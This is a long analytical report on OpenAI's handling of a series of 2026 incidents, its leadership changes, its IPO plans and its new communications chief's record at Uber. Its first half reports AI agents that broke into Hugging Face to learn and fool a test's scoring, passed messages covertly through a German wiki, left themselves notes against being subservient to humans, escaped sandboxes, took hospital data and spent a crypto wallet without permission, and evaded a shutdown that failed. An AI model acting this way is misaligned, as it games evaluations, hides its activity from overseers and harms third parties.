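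In the same update, on 28 July, OpenAI explained that one of the models was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI had caused confusion on 21 July by calling the model "pre-release", which sounds like a product about to go on sale. Fortune (2026) compared the update's seven bullet points with the 23-page report Hugging Face published at about the same time, and wrote that OpenAI faced significant pressure to share more.

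OpenAI did not say in the statement or its July updates whether the agents had touched ChatGPT users' data. In its account of 26 August, it said they had not. Most users would have wanted this good news in the first paragraph on the first day, unless OpenAI was not yet sure of it.

Two employees, the safety researcher Eric Wallace and the security engineer Michael Dalton, added the most important detail. They told an audience at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, that the origins of the breach went back to 7 May, two months before the break-in. The public learned this second-hand, as Fortune relied on a report from another outlet, Ground Level AI, which had attended the session.

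On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the behaviour of AI systems, published a 91-page analysis. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not published the instructions it gave the agents. It had also left out the agents' messages that Wallace and Dalton had shown at Black Hat.

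The two groups also corrected OpenAI's explanation of the motive. In July the company had written that the agents broke in to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary, so it could revise them without much embarrassment.

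### The German wiki

OpenAI's worst failure of disclosure involved a much less serious incident. On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over parts of DseWiki, a little-used German programming site, and exchanged messages there. Willison (2026) wrote about the discovery within hours in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* and named the four outside researchers who made it. The researchers had counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents.

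*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) states that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. In its statement on X, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident, and that date is still not public. Researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI looked at the site. They took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

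An OpenAI spokesperson denied part of this in a statement that appears in Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The denial is narrower than the accusation as Nolan describes it. The employees complained that executives had wanted silence, and a company can investigate an incident thoroughly without telling anyone.

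A spokesperson also told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't publish a separate report. A few days later, Fortune reported that agents had reached twelve more websites, and again the news came from outside researchers.

### Did disclosure become faster or fuller?

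On 16 September, OpenAI responded by launching a procedure for reporting cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions, which researchers call misalignment (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

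The first six reports contained material that few companies would volunteer. One model, for example, had left notes on 27 occasions telling itself not to be subservient to humans. However, the procedure is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to report an incident.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent again got out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing AI models, and reached the internet. OpenAI published a technical report on 25 September and paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quoted Micah Carroll, a researcher who leads some of OpenAI's work on preparing for risks and had posted about the pause on X.

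In mid-October, OpenAI added four more incidents to its public list. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all four happened in June and that the company discovered three of them only in August or September. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it.

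| Incident | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 20 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| German wiki | Not public | 4 September | Reuters |
| Sandbox escape of 20 September | 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI |
| Four incidents in June | August or September for three of them | Mid-October | OpenAI |

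OpenAI did not get faster at disclosing incidents. It took a day to disclose its role in the July incident and five days to disclose the September escape. It discovered the use of the cryptocurrency wallet in September and disclosed it in mid-October, about two to six weeks later.

An account that starts in July favors OpenAI, though. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, reported it to the police and found the address of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed quiet for long.

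The disclosures became fuller, and OpenAI made more of them on its own initiative. By 16 October its list had 19 incidents, the latest from 6 October, and it marked the ones it considered critical. But OpenAI did not name the government website, and it did not immediately answer when Fortune asked.

It is also hard to know how complete the list is. In the week of the September announcement, the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it when Kahn wrote. He also counted dozens of acknowledged incidents, while the list had 19 three weeks later. The counts may differ because one report can cover repeated incidents.

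### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Most of the named critics object to OpenAI having so much control over what the public learns. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not have covered these events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". He wants the law to require disclosure.

Others criticised the outside review of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI set the review's terms, limited it to roughly the week of the break-in and gave the three reviewers only a few days at its offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on OpenAI for access and want to stay on good terms with it.

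After the Hugging Face incident, the congressmen Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said that the company refused to answer. If OpenAI already knew about the wiki when it received the letter, this is the most damaging criticism.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, whose AI law requires companies to report serious incidents. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so Bores's question has no public answer. Bores, Casar and Ryan are all Democrats. Casar and Bores had campaigned for stricter AI rules, and Ryan promised hearings if the party won the House.

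OpenAI's main defence is that it acted in good faith and that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. The industry does lack a standard, but this is a better excuse for the wiki than for a break-in, because companies have long experience of announcing data theft and almost none of announcing that their software has been writing notes on someone else's website. The lack of a standard also didn't stop OpenAI from publishing, and within two weeks of the Reuters story it had written its own procedure.

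The company has also earned some praise. METR thanked it for about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and called this "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. In July Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for a candid report on a misaligned internal model that it had taken offline. He wrote that OpenAI had kept the report off its official account because it worried about seeming to advertise how powerful its models were, and he agreed with that decision. The communications team risks seeming to boast if it announces a safety failure loudly, and seeming to hide the failure if it doesn't.

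### Altman's remarks and public opinion

In a remark that Umoh quotes without a date, Altman said that OpenAI has communicated badly if the public misunderstands its approach to safety. This is generous to the public, but Altman was assuming that OpenAI has a consistent approach to communicate, and his own statements in these months were hard to reconcile.

In August, Sam Altman criticised the AI industry on David Senra's podcast for dwelling on extinction and job losses. He wanted it to talk about personal freedom and new small businesses instead, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. That month, OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the world. In September, the company said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet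 Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

Altman's interviews that autumn had a similar problem. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (15 September 2026), he called the July incident OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call and promised that "we will not put the world in harm’s way". He also argued that AI companies should report serious accidents more openly, less than two weeks after Reuters revealed one that OpenAI had not reported.

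Three weeks later, Altman told Politico that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two positions are compatible, since someone can accept car accidents and still refuse to risk a catastrophe. But few people read both interviews closely enough to see that.

Meanwhile, Americans were uneasy about AI. Umoh cites an August 2026 Pew survey in which 8% of respondents were more excited than concerned, down from 18% in 2021. Respondents could also say they were equally excited and concerned, so the other 92% were not all opponents.

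In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of US adults said that AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data.

These polls measure opinions of AI, not of OpenAI. Pew's figure began falling long before the agents attacked anyone, and some respondents may have been thinking of their jobs or their electricity bills. Pollsters would have to ask about OpenAI by name, before and after July, to show whether the incidents or the company's explanations changed anyone's opinion of it.

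### Which failures a communications chief could have fixed

The headline of 21 July, the "pre-release" model, the missing sentence about users' data and the mismatch between "could have" and "should have" were all editing problems that a communications chief could easily have fixed. An experienced deputy could have caught them too. These problems probably did modest harm, since reporters understood quite quickly what had happened.

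The contradictions in Altman's remarks would have been harder to fix. A communications chief could have briefed him before the Politico interview and reminded him what he had told Fortune, but he might not have taken the advice.

The silence about the wiki is the clearest case where a senior communications executive might have made a large difference. Somebody was likely to find more than 15,000 edits on a public website, and a communications chief could have argued that OpenAI should announce the incident itself rather than confirm it after a Reuters exclusive. But somebody would have had to tell the chief about the wiki first. If the employees' account is right, the chief would then have had to change other executives' minds, and an interim head is in a weak position to do that.

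Much of the delay in disclosing the incidents came before OpenAI had detected them, and shortening it would have taken better monitoring rather than a better press office. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week later. The cryptocurrency payment happened on 26 June, but OpenAI didn't discover it until September, at least 67 days later, and published it about 110 days after the event.

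The September escape was also an engineering failure. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown didn't work (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026), and OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). The escape was especially damaging because OpenAI had announced stronger security a month earlier, on 18 August. A communications chief could have insisted on a cautious announcement, but only engineers could have made the security strong enough to justify a confident one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described stronger containment and the return to training.

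Internal escalation, the rules for who tells whom about a problem, falls between the two. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were using OpenAI's systems in ways nobody had intended, but the test continued. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to raise concerns, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. A communications chief could ask to be among the people the responders call. If the responders had called the communications team in June, it would have had more than three weeks to ask questions before OpenAI had to explain itself publicly.

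## Rebuilding the management before a share sale

While OpenAI was explaining what its agents had done, it was replacing much of its senior management. Between April and August 2026 it lost Altman's deputy, its longtime chief operating officer, its chief revenue officer and several of the people in charge of safety. It appointed Hazelbaker in November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

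### The departures and Brockman's growing role

The changes began in April, when Fidji Simo went on medical leave and OpenAI divided up her work, according to Axios. Greg Brockman took over products, while Sarah Friar shared business and operations with Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects, and Dresser took on most of his old duties while still running sales.

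OpenAI presumably meant some of this to be temporary, since Simo expected to be away for "several weeks". But in July she left permanently, apart from an advisory role, and Brockman took charge of the ChatGPT business, as PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported.

Lightcap and Dresser announced their departures in the same week of August. Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that she had made "the difficult decision" to leave, and OpenAI wrote that she would pursue other opportunities. But The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman called her and told her that her time at the company was coming to an end. She had been in the job for eight months. Companies often describe dismissals politely, and this does little harm. The call is more interesting as evidence of Brockman's authority, because it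 is something he did rather than someone's impression of him.

Her replacement, Dali Rajic, had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity company that Google had recently bought. His main task is to sell more to large organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*, OpenAI expected business customers to provide half of its revenue by the end of the year.

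The other evidence about Brockman is weaker. Axios relied on unnamed sources, one of whom called him "a founder in founder mode". Another described the departures as a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders, so that source may support the changes. *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) repeats The Verge's view that Altman remains chief executive while Brockman now runs daily operations. These accounts agree, and together they make it likely that Brockman now runs most of the business.

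That makes him a more powerful boss for Hazelbaker. If she asks him to delay a product, he will probably hear objections from Rajic's salespeople too.

OpenAI also lost some of the people best known for speaking on its behalf, including Simo and Dresser, who was the main presenter at a recent event for business customers and often spoke to reporters. Among the safety staff, Axios listed the exits of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. They left in a summer when OpenAI badly needed people who could explain its agents' behaviour. Reporters tend to trust a safety researcher more than a press officer, so a new communications chief can't fully make up for their loss.

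### Who deals with governments, investors and the public

OpenAI was also hiring. The table lists the senior people it recruited from June onwards to deal with governments, investors or the public.

| Date (2026) | Recruit | Post | Audience | Place in the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Dean Ball | Head of Strategic Futures | Governments | Reports to Kwon |
| July | Josh King | Vice president of communications | Investors | Reports to Friar |
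| September | Jessica Schumer, Caulder Harvill-Childs, Thomas MacLellan | State policy posts | State governments | Lehane's global affairs team |
| 2 November | Dan Driscoll | Senior counselor for national security modernization | Governments and allies | Advises senior leaders |
| 3 November | Jill Hazelbaker | Chief corporate affairs officer | Public, press and staff | Reports to Brockman |

The dates for Driscoll and Hazelbaker are announcement dates, and the date for Ball is his planned first day. Five of the seven recruits deal mainly with governments.

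Ball was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, says his new team works on the risks of advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and the relations between AI developers, governments and society. Among the state recruits, Harvill-Childs, a Republican who came from Meta, covers the Southeast, and MacLellan handles cyber defence policy. Axios connects their hiring to Lehane's plan for large states to pass similar AI laws, which would serve as a national standard without action by Congress.

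Driscoll was secretary of the US Army until September, when he left after reported clashes with the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. OpenAI created the post for him, and he will advise on the use of AI in national security and cybersecurity. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Gwanhoo Lee of American University, who said the company hires senior officials to strengthen its business with government agencies. Lee also saw a possible conflict of interest. At the Pentagon, Driscoll had pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, and OpenAI sells commercial software. If reporters pursue that connection, Hazelbaker's team will get the questions.

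These people work in different parts of the company, and their audiences want to hear different things. Rajic's customers and King's investors may want to know how much work a company can do with fewer employees. Ball's team is supposed to study how that will affect jobs, and Altman wants the public to hear about new small businesses. These messages can all be true, but a senator or reporter could easily compare the sales pitch with the policy paper. Hazelbaker can try to make the statements consistent, but she doesn't manage most of the people who will make them.

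The timing of Hazelbaker's appointment fits with preparations for a share sale, but OpenAI would have needed a communications chief even if it had planned to stay private. It first offered her the job in the spring, when it had been without one for only a few months.

### Preparing to face investors

OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a public share sale. Confidential filing lets the regulator's staff review a draft before competitors and reporters can read it. The company must publish the document at least 15 days before its executives start touring to pitch the shares to investors.

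OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) consists of one paragraph and a legal notice. The company said it expected the news to leak and had not decided on timing. It gave no price or number of shares. The notice refers to Rule 135, which allows a company to announce a planned offering if it discloses very few details.

King arrived the following month to run financial communications, and Brunswick Group supports him on the IPO. He works under Friar, which makes sense because most of what he has to explain is numbers. She will also play a leading role in taking the company public, according to Estrada (2026) in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. OpenAI filled King's post about four months before it found a communications chief. Investors may have been the higher priority, though a vice president is also easier to find than a top executive.

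His hardest task may be the annualised revenue run rate. This is revenue from a short period, such as a month, extended to a full year, so $4 billion in one month gives a run rate of $48 billion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. It had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's expectations. OpenAI replied that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Both statements can be true, since the third quarter ended in September, before the flat period.

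OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products, and that investors would like a clearer picture. They will get one when the S-1 becomes public, because it must contain audited accounts, which will make it much easier to check whether OpenAI has chosen a flattering measure.

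King and Hazelbaker will also have to deal with remarks that please one audience and worry another. In September, Altman defended OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit and a business, saying the company must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. This may reassure people who fear that OpenAI will put profit before safety, but it may also lead prospective shareholders to want a lower price.

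### When OpenAI might go public, and at what value

As of 4 December, OpenAI plans to go public at some point in 2027, according to Forlini. The date has moved around:

- In early June, Altman told staff to expect an IPO "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026).
- In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. CNBC learned of this from two people familiar with her remarks.
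- On 11 September, Altman ruled out 2026 in an interview with Fortune.

Altman gave safety as his reason for the delay, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and saying that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. The company also had commercial reasons to wait. Ma notes that the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, after SpaceX's shares jumped and then fell following its IPO. That report came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so safety was probably not the only cause of the delay, and perhaps not the original one.

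OpenAI can afford to wait for a while. Friar reminded staff that the company raised $122 billion in March, Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. A source told Forlini that OpenAI now has $130 billion on its balance sheet, and The Information reported that the company expects to burn $45 billion this year. At that rate the money would last almost three years, but $45 billion is already more than the company had previously expected to spend.

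The reported valuation of up to $1.5 trillion dates from September and is out of date. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in August. The company then tried to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in late October. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) quotes sources who called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. Within days, OpenAI had also cut the amount it wanted to about $20 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). In December it was still struggling to raise that much.

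The company could be valued quite differently in an IPO than in a private round. In a private round, OpenAI negotiates with a few large investors, some of whom want more than shares, which are all that IPO buyers get. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were likely to be the largest backers, and their deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region.

### How controversy could lower the price

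Paul Argenti, the Dartmouth professor, told Forlini he worries about the share sale because repeated damage to OpenAI's reputation could lead investors to demand a higher risk premium, the extra return they want for holding a riskier asset. A higher premium would lower the share price.

For example, suppose an investment is expected to pay $110 in a year. An investor who wants a 10% return will pay $100 for it today. An investor who thinks it is riskier and wants 12% will pay only about $98, although the expected payment is the same.

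For a company whose cash flow grows at a steady rate forever, the equivalent formula is:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose cash flow grows by 5% a year and investors require a 10% return. The difference is 5%, so a company worth $1.5 trillion would need a cash flow of $75 billion next year. If a series of scandals raises the required return to 10.5%, the same $75 billion is divided by 5.5%, and the company is worth about $1.364 trillion. The increase of half a percentage point cuts the value by about 9%, or $136 billion. At the more recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, the loss would be about $114 billion.

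The result depends heavily on the growth rate. The same half point would cut the value by less than 7% if growth were 3%, and by more than 14% if growth were 7%. So Argenti's concern is more serious for a company like OpenAI, whose investors are paying mostly for distant profits.

But the formula describes OpenAI poorly. The company spends more cash than it brings in, and $75 billion is more than its annualised revenue. Anyone who pays $1.5 trillion for it expects many years of growth far above 5% before it reaches something like the steady state in the example. The calculation can show how sensitive a price is to the required return, but it can't be used to value OpenAI.

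### Would a communications chief change it?

The half point is an assumption. Argenti gave no figure, and no evidence found so far shows how much, if at all, OpenAI's controversies have raised the return investors want.

Standard finance theory also gives a reason to doubt that the effect would come through the risk premium. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies doesn't need much extra return for the risk of a scandal at one of them, because the others will mostly be unaffected. That investor is more likely to forecast lower cash flow for OpenAI, because customers may leave, lawsuits may cost money or regulators may delay products. The share price falls either way, so Argenti could be right about the effect on price even if the risk premium isn't the cause. The risk premium could matter more if a scandal made investors expect strict laws for every AI company, because spreading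 money among AI companies would offer little protection.

How much Hazelbaker can help depends on what worries investors. If they worry because they can't tell how many more incidents OpenAI is withholding, fuller and faster disclosure could help, and she can argue for it. If they worry that another escaped agent will halt OpenAI's training for weeks, they need evidence of better security. The S-1 will also have to describe the main risks, whatever she would prefer to emphasise.

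Even a small effect would be worth a lot of money. In the same example, suppose she prevented a tenth of the increase, or 0.05 percentage points. A rise of that size from 10% would cost about $15 billion, so OpenAI could think she is worth hiring without believing she will transform its reputation. But a 1% difference in value would be impossible to distinguish from ordinary market movements, so nobody is likely to find out whether she caused it.

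The October funding round shows how large those movements are. OpenAI cut the valuation it was asking for by $150 billion, slightly more than the whole loss in the worked example. Dina reported that some investors were reducing their commitments as AI stocks fell, and in December Forlini suggested slowing revenue growth as another reason for the company's difficulties. Controversy may also have contributed, but neither article makes that case.

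Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did go public in November, after controversies of its own. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of developing AI irresponsibly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called publicly for slower progress in AI. The IPO raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which Landymore describes as slightly lower than expected. By 4 December the company's shares were trading 45% above the IPO price.

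So public alarm about AI does not prevent a company from selling its shares at a very high price. The alarm could still have lowered the price, since nobody knows what investors would have paid in a calmer autumn. Anthropic also had stronger finances. In the second quarter its revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time and it made a small operating profit, while OpenAI's losses widened. The companies' controversies differed too, since a researcher's resignation is not the same kind of trouble as agents that break into another company. If OpenAI sells its shares for less than Anthropic did, investors could blame any of these differences, and comparing only two companies can't show which was responsible.

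## Hazelbaker's record at Uber

Hazelbaker ran communications and public policy at Uber when the ride-hailing company went public in May 2019, following a long run of scandals and less than two years after its co-founder Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive. Her time there is the best evidence of how she might do the job at OpenAI, although most of the records describe Uber's actions rather than hers.

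### Her career before and at Uber

She began in politics. In her mid-twenties she was communications director of John McCain's presidential campaign, from 2007 to 2008, and in 2009 she was press secretary for Michael Bloomberg's re-election campaign as mayor of New York. Uber's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator to disclose her promotion to president, gives these dates. She joined Google in January 2010 and ran its corporate communications team. According to Uber's biography of her, *Jill Hazelbaker*, she later led Google's communications in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and its government relations in Europe. In October 2014 she moved to Snap, the social media company, where she led communications and public policy for a year.

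She then held four posts at Uber:

| Dates | Post | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to April 2017 | Vice president, communications and public policy | Deputy to Rachel Whetstone, who ran both departments |
| April 2017 to June 2019 | Senior vice president, communications and public policy | Ran both departments |
| June 2019 to May 2026 | Chief marketing officer and senior vice president | Added marketing |
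| From 11 May 2026 | President and chief corporate affairs officer | Added human resources, recruiting, real estate and safety operations |

Constantin relays a Bloomberg report that Hazelbaker led policy and communications under Kalanick. She did so for only about ten weeks, from mid-April 2017, when she took over from Whetstone, until Kalanick resigned on 20 June. Almost all of her work as head of communications was for his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi.

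Her last promotion came with stock awards worth $5 million, a quarter in options and the rest in restricted stock units, which would become shares only if she met certain conditions, including staying for a set time. She announced her departure six months later, so she probably gave up most of the award, and OpenAI may have had to compensate her for the loss.

In June 2026, about a month after Hazelbaker's promotion to president, Uber cut 23% of the jobs in the division that handles human resources, recruitment and workplaces. Transport Topics' *Uber Cuts 23% of People Division as New President Takes Over* describes the cut as part of her effort to simplify the division, and puts it at less than 1% of Uber's 34,000 employees. This is the clearest decision on record from her short presidency, but it is evidence of how she manages a department, not of how she handles the public.

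### The crisis of 2017

In January 2017 users began deleting the Uber app because they believed the company had tried to profit from a taxi drivers' strike against President Trump's immigration ban. On 19 February Susan Fowler, a former engineer, wrote on her blog that her manager had propositioned her on her first day with a new team. She took screenshots to human resources, which told her that the man was a "high performer" and that this was his first offence, as WGBH (2017) reported. Other women later told her that they had complained about him too.

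Kalanick ordered an internal investigation. Then a video came out in which he berated an Uber driver. By 12 April eight senior people had left, including the company's president, Jeff Jones, according to *These Are All the Top Uber Executives Who’ve Left Since February* (Farber, 2017). Whetstone was the eighth, and neither she nor Uber gave a detailed reason. In a memo to staff, Kalanick praised Hazelbaker, her replacement, as "brilliant at seeing around corners".

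Uber's most substantial public reply that spring was a press call in March. Uber (2017) published the prepared remarks of the three speakers. Arianna Huffington, a director, promised that there would be no more room for "brilliant jerks" and described the search for a chief operating officer who could work with Kalanick as a peer. Liane Hornsey, the head of human resources, had held more than 100 listening sessions with staff and found what she called a "cult of the individual". Rachel Holt, who ran the business in the United States and Canada, announced fairer rules for drivers. Uber had suspended one driver in Toronto over three complaints in 8,000 trips, and in future it would consider a driver's whole history.

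Holt also reported that Americans had taken more Uber trips in the previous week than ever before, even though the company was in disgrace. People will use a convenient product from a company they don't trust, so the billion weekly users OpenAI cites don't prove that the public trusts it.

None of the published remarks are by Hazelbaker. Her part in those weeks is known mainly from a book by Mike Isaac, a New York Times reporter. As Business Insider retells it, Whetstone suggested that Kalanick rely on his own communications staff instead of hiring an outside firm. Kalanick lost his temper and told Whetstone and Hazelbaker that they weren't "strategic or creative enough" to get Uber out of its trouble. They picked up their things and walked out. Later the executives gathered at Hazelbaker's house in San Francisco for pizza and beer, where Kalanick writhed on the carpet and repeated that he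 was a terrible person.

Isaac's account suggests that Hazelbaker will stand up to a founder, at least when he has just insulted her. It is much weaker evidence that she could change a founder's behaviour, but she was in charge under Kalanick for only ten weeks, which would have been too short for anyone to change his.

In June, Uber emailed an apology to former customers, admitting that it had grown too fast and neglected the people who had helped it succeed. Fortune (2017) reported the email on 19 June, along with criticism from Fowler. Hazelbaker's department may well have written the apology, but her name isn't on it. Kalanick resigned on 20 June, evidently because several large investors had demanded it.

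### The data breach that Uber kept secret

Khosrowshahi became chief executive in August 2017 and found that Uber had been hiding a data breach. Two hackers had downloaded files from the company's cloud storage in the autumn of 2016, using an access key that an Uber engineer had posted on a code-sharing website. Uber learned of this in November 2016, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. The company paid the hackers $100,000 through its "bug bounty" programme, which rewards people who report security flaws, and told neither its users nor the regulators. The FTC was investigating Uber's data security at the time.

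Khosrowshahi disclosed the breach on 21 November 2017, about a year after Uber discovered it and three months after he joined the company. In *2016 Data Security Incident*, Khosrowshahi (2017) wrote that the hackers had taken personal information about 57 million users around the world, including the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 American drivers. He admitted that Uber had failed to notify them and said he would not make excuses.

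In the post, Khosrowshahi was more open about Uber's silence than about the breach itself. He stressed that the data had been on a third party's cloud service and that the hackers hadn't broken into Uber's own systems, but he didn't mention the engineer's key. He also wrote that Uber had "obtained assurances" that the hackers had destroyed the data, but not that it had paid them. Uber confirmed the payment that day, according to Reuters' *Uber Paid Hackers $100,000 to Keep Secret a Massive Data Breach* (2017). Someone who read only the post would have missed the payment, much as someone who read only OpenAI's headline of 21 July could have missed whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

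Hazelbaker was running communications by then and probably worked on the announcement, but it isn't publicly known who drafted it or when she first heard of the breach. Prosecutors charged only one Uber executive over the cover-up, chief security officer Joe Sullivan.

Uber fired Sullivan, and three senior managers in his department resigned on 1 December, as Reuters' *3 Uber Security Managers Resign After New CEO Criticizes Past Practices* (2017) reported. The company later paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and agreed to adopt a plan for notifying people of future breaches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2022). It also accepted a stricter FTC settlement that allows civil penalties if it fails to report certain incidents.

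In July 2022 Uber admitted the cover-up in an agreement that spared it from prosecution, and a jury convicted Sullivan that October. *White Collar* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Sidley, lists the government's reasons for sparing the company, including the change of leadership in 2017, the prompt investigation and disclosure that followed, and the money Uber had since spent on restructuring. Stempel (2022) reported that the US attorney in San Francisco, Stephanie Hinds, credited the new executives with setting "a strong tone from the top".

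This is the closest thing to an official explanation of Uber's recovery, and it credits new leaders and new conduct. But the prosecutors were deciding whether to charge the company, so they did not need to find out why the public might trust it again. Announcing the breach, which Uber's previous leaders had avoided for most of a year, was itself an act of communication.

### Proposition 22

By 2020 Uber's biggest political problem was Assembly Bill 5, a California law that took effect that January and threatened its way of doing business. The law required companies to treat workers as employees unless they were free from the company's control, did work outside its usual business and had an independent trade in the same kind of work. The requirement that the work be outside the company's usual business was especially hard for Uber to meet, because driving passengers looks very much like its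 usual business. Uber argued that it ran a technology platform and that the drivers were its customers.

In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and its rival Lyft to reclassify their drivers. Khosrowshahi warned that Uber would probably have to shut down in the state for a time, but an appeal court let the companies carry on while they challenged the order.

Meanwhile Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies were asking voters to approve Proposition 22, a ballot measure that would classify app-based drivers as independent contractors. In return drivers would get some benefits that contractors normally lack, such as accident insurance and, for those who drove enough hours, money towards health insurance. The measure would also guarantee them 120% of the local minimum wage, plus 30 cents a mile for expenses, but only for the time between accepting a ride and finishing it.

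The labour unions' main objection to the pay guarantee was that waiting time was unpaid. Suppose the minimum wage is $15 and a driver is logged in for ten hours but spends only six of them fetching and carrying passengers. The guarantee is $18 an hour for those six hours, or $108, which works out at $10.80 an hour over the whole day. In 2019 Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley calculated that the guarantee came to $5.64 an hour after accounting for waiting time, the full cost of running a car and the loss of an employee's benefits. Contractors also have no right to overtime pay or unemployment insurance under state law, and generally can't form a union with the legal protections that employees have.

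Uber replied that most of its drivers worked part-time and valued choosing their own hours. It argued that if it had to employ them, it would keep far fewer, schedule their shifts and raise its prices. Khosrowshahi wrote in August 2020 that drivers should have both flexibility and benefits, but that existing law made companies choose between them. The critics answered, correctly, that nothing in employment law forbids flexible hours. But Uber would have had less reason to offer them, since it would have been paying drivers even when they had no passengers.

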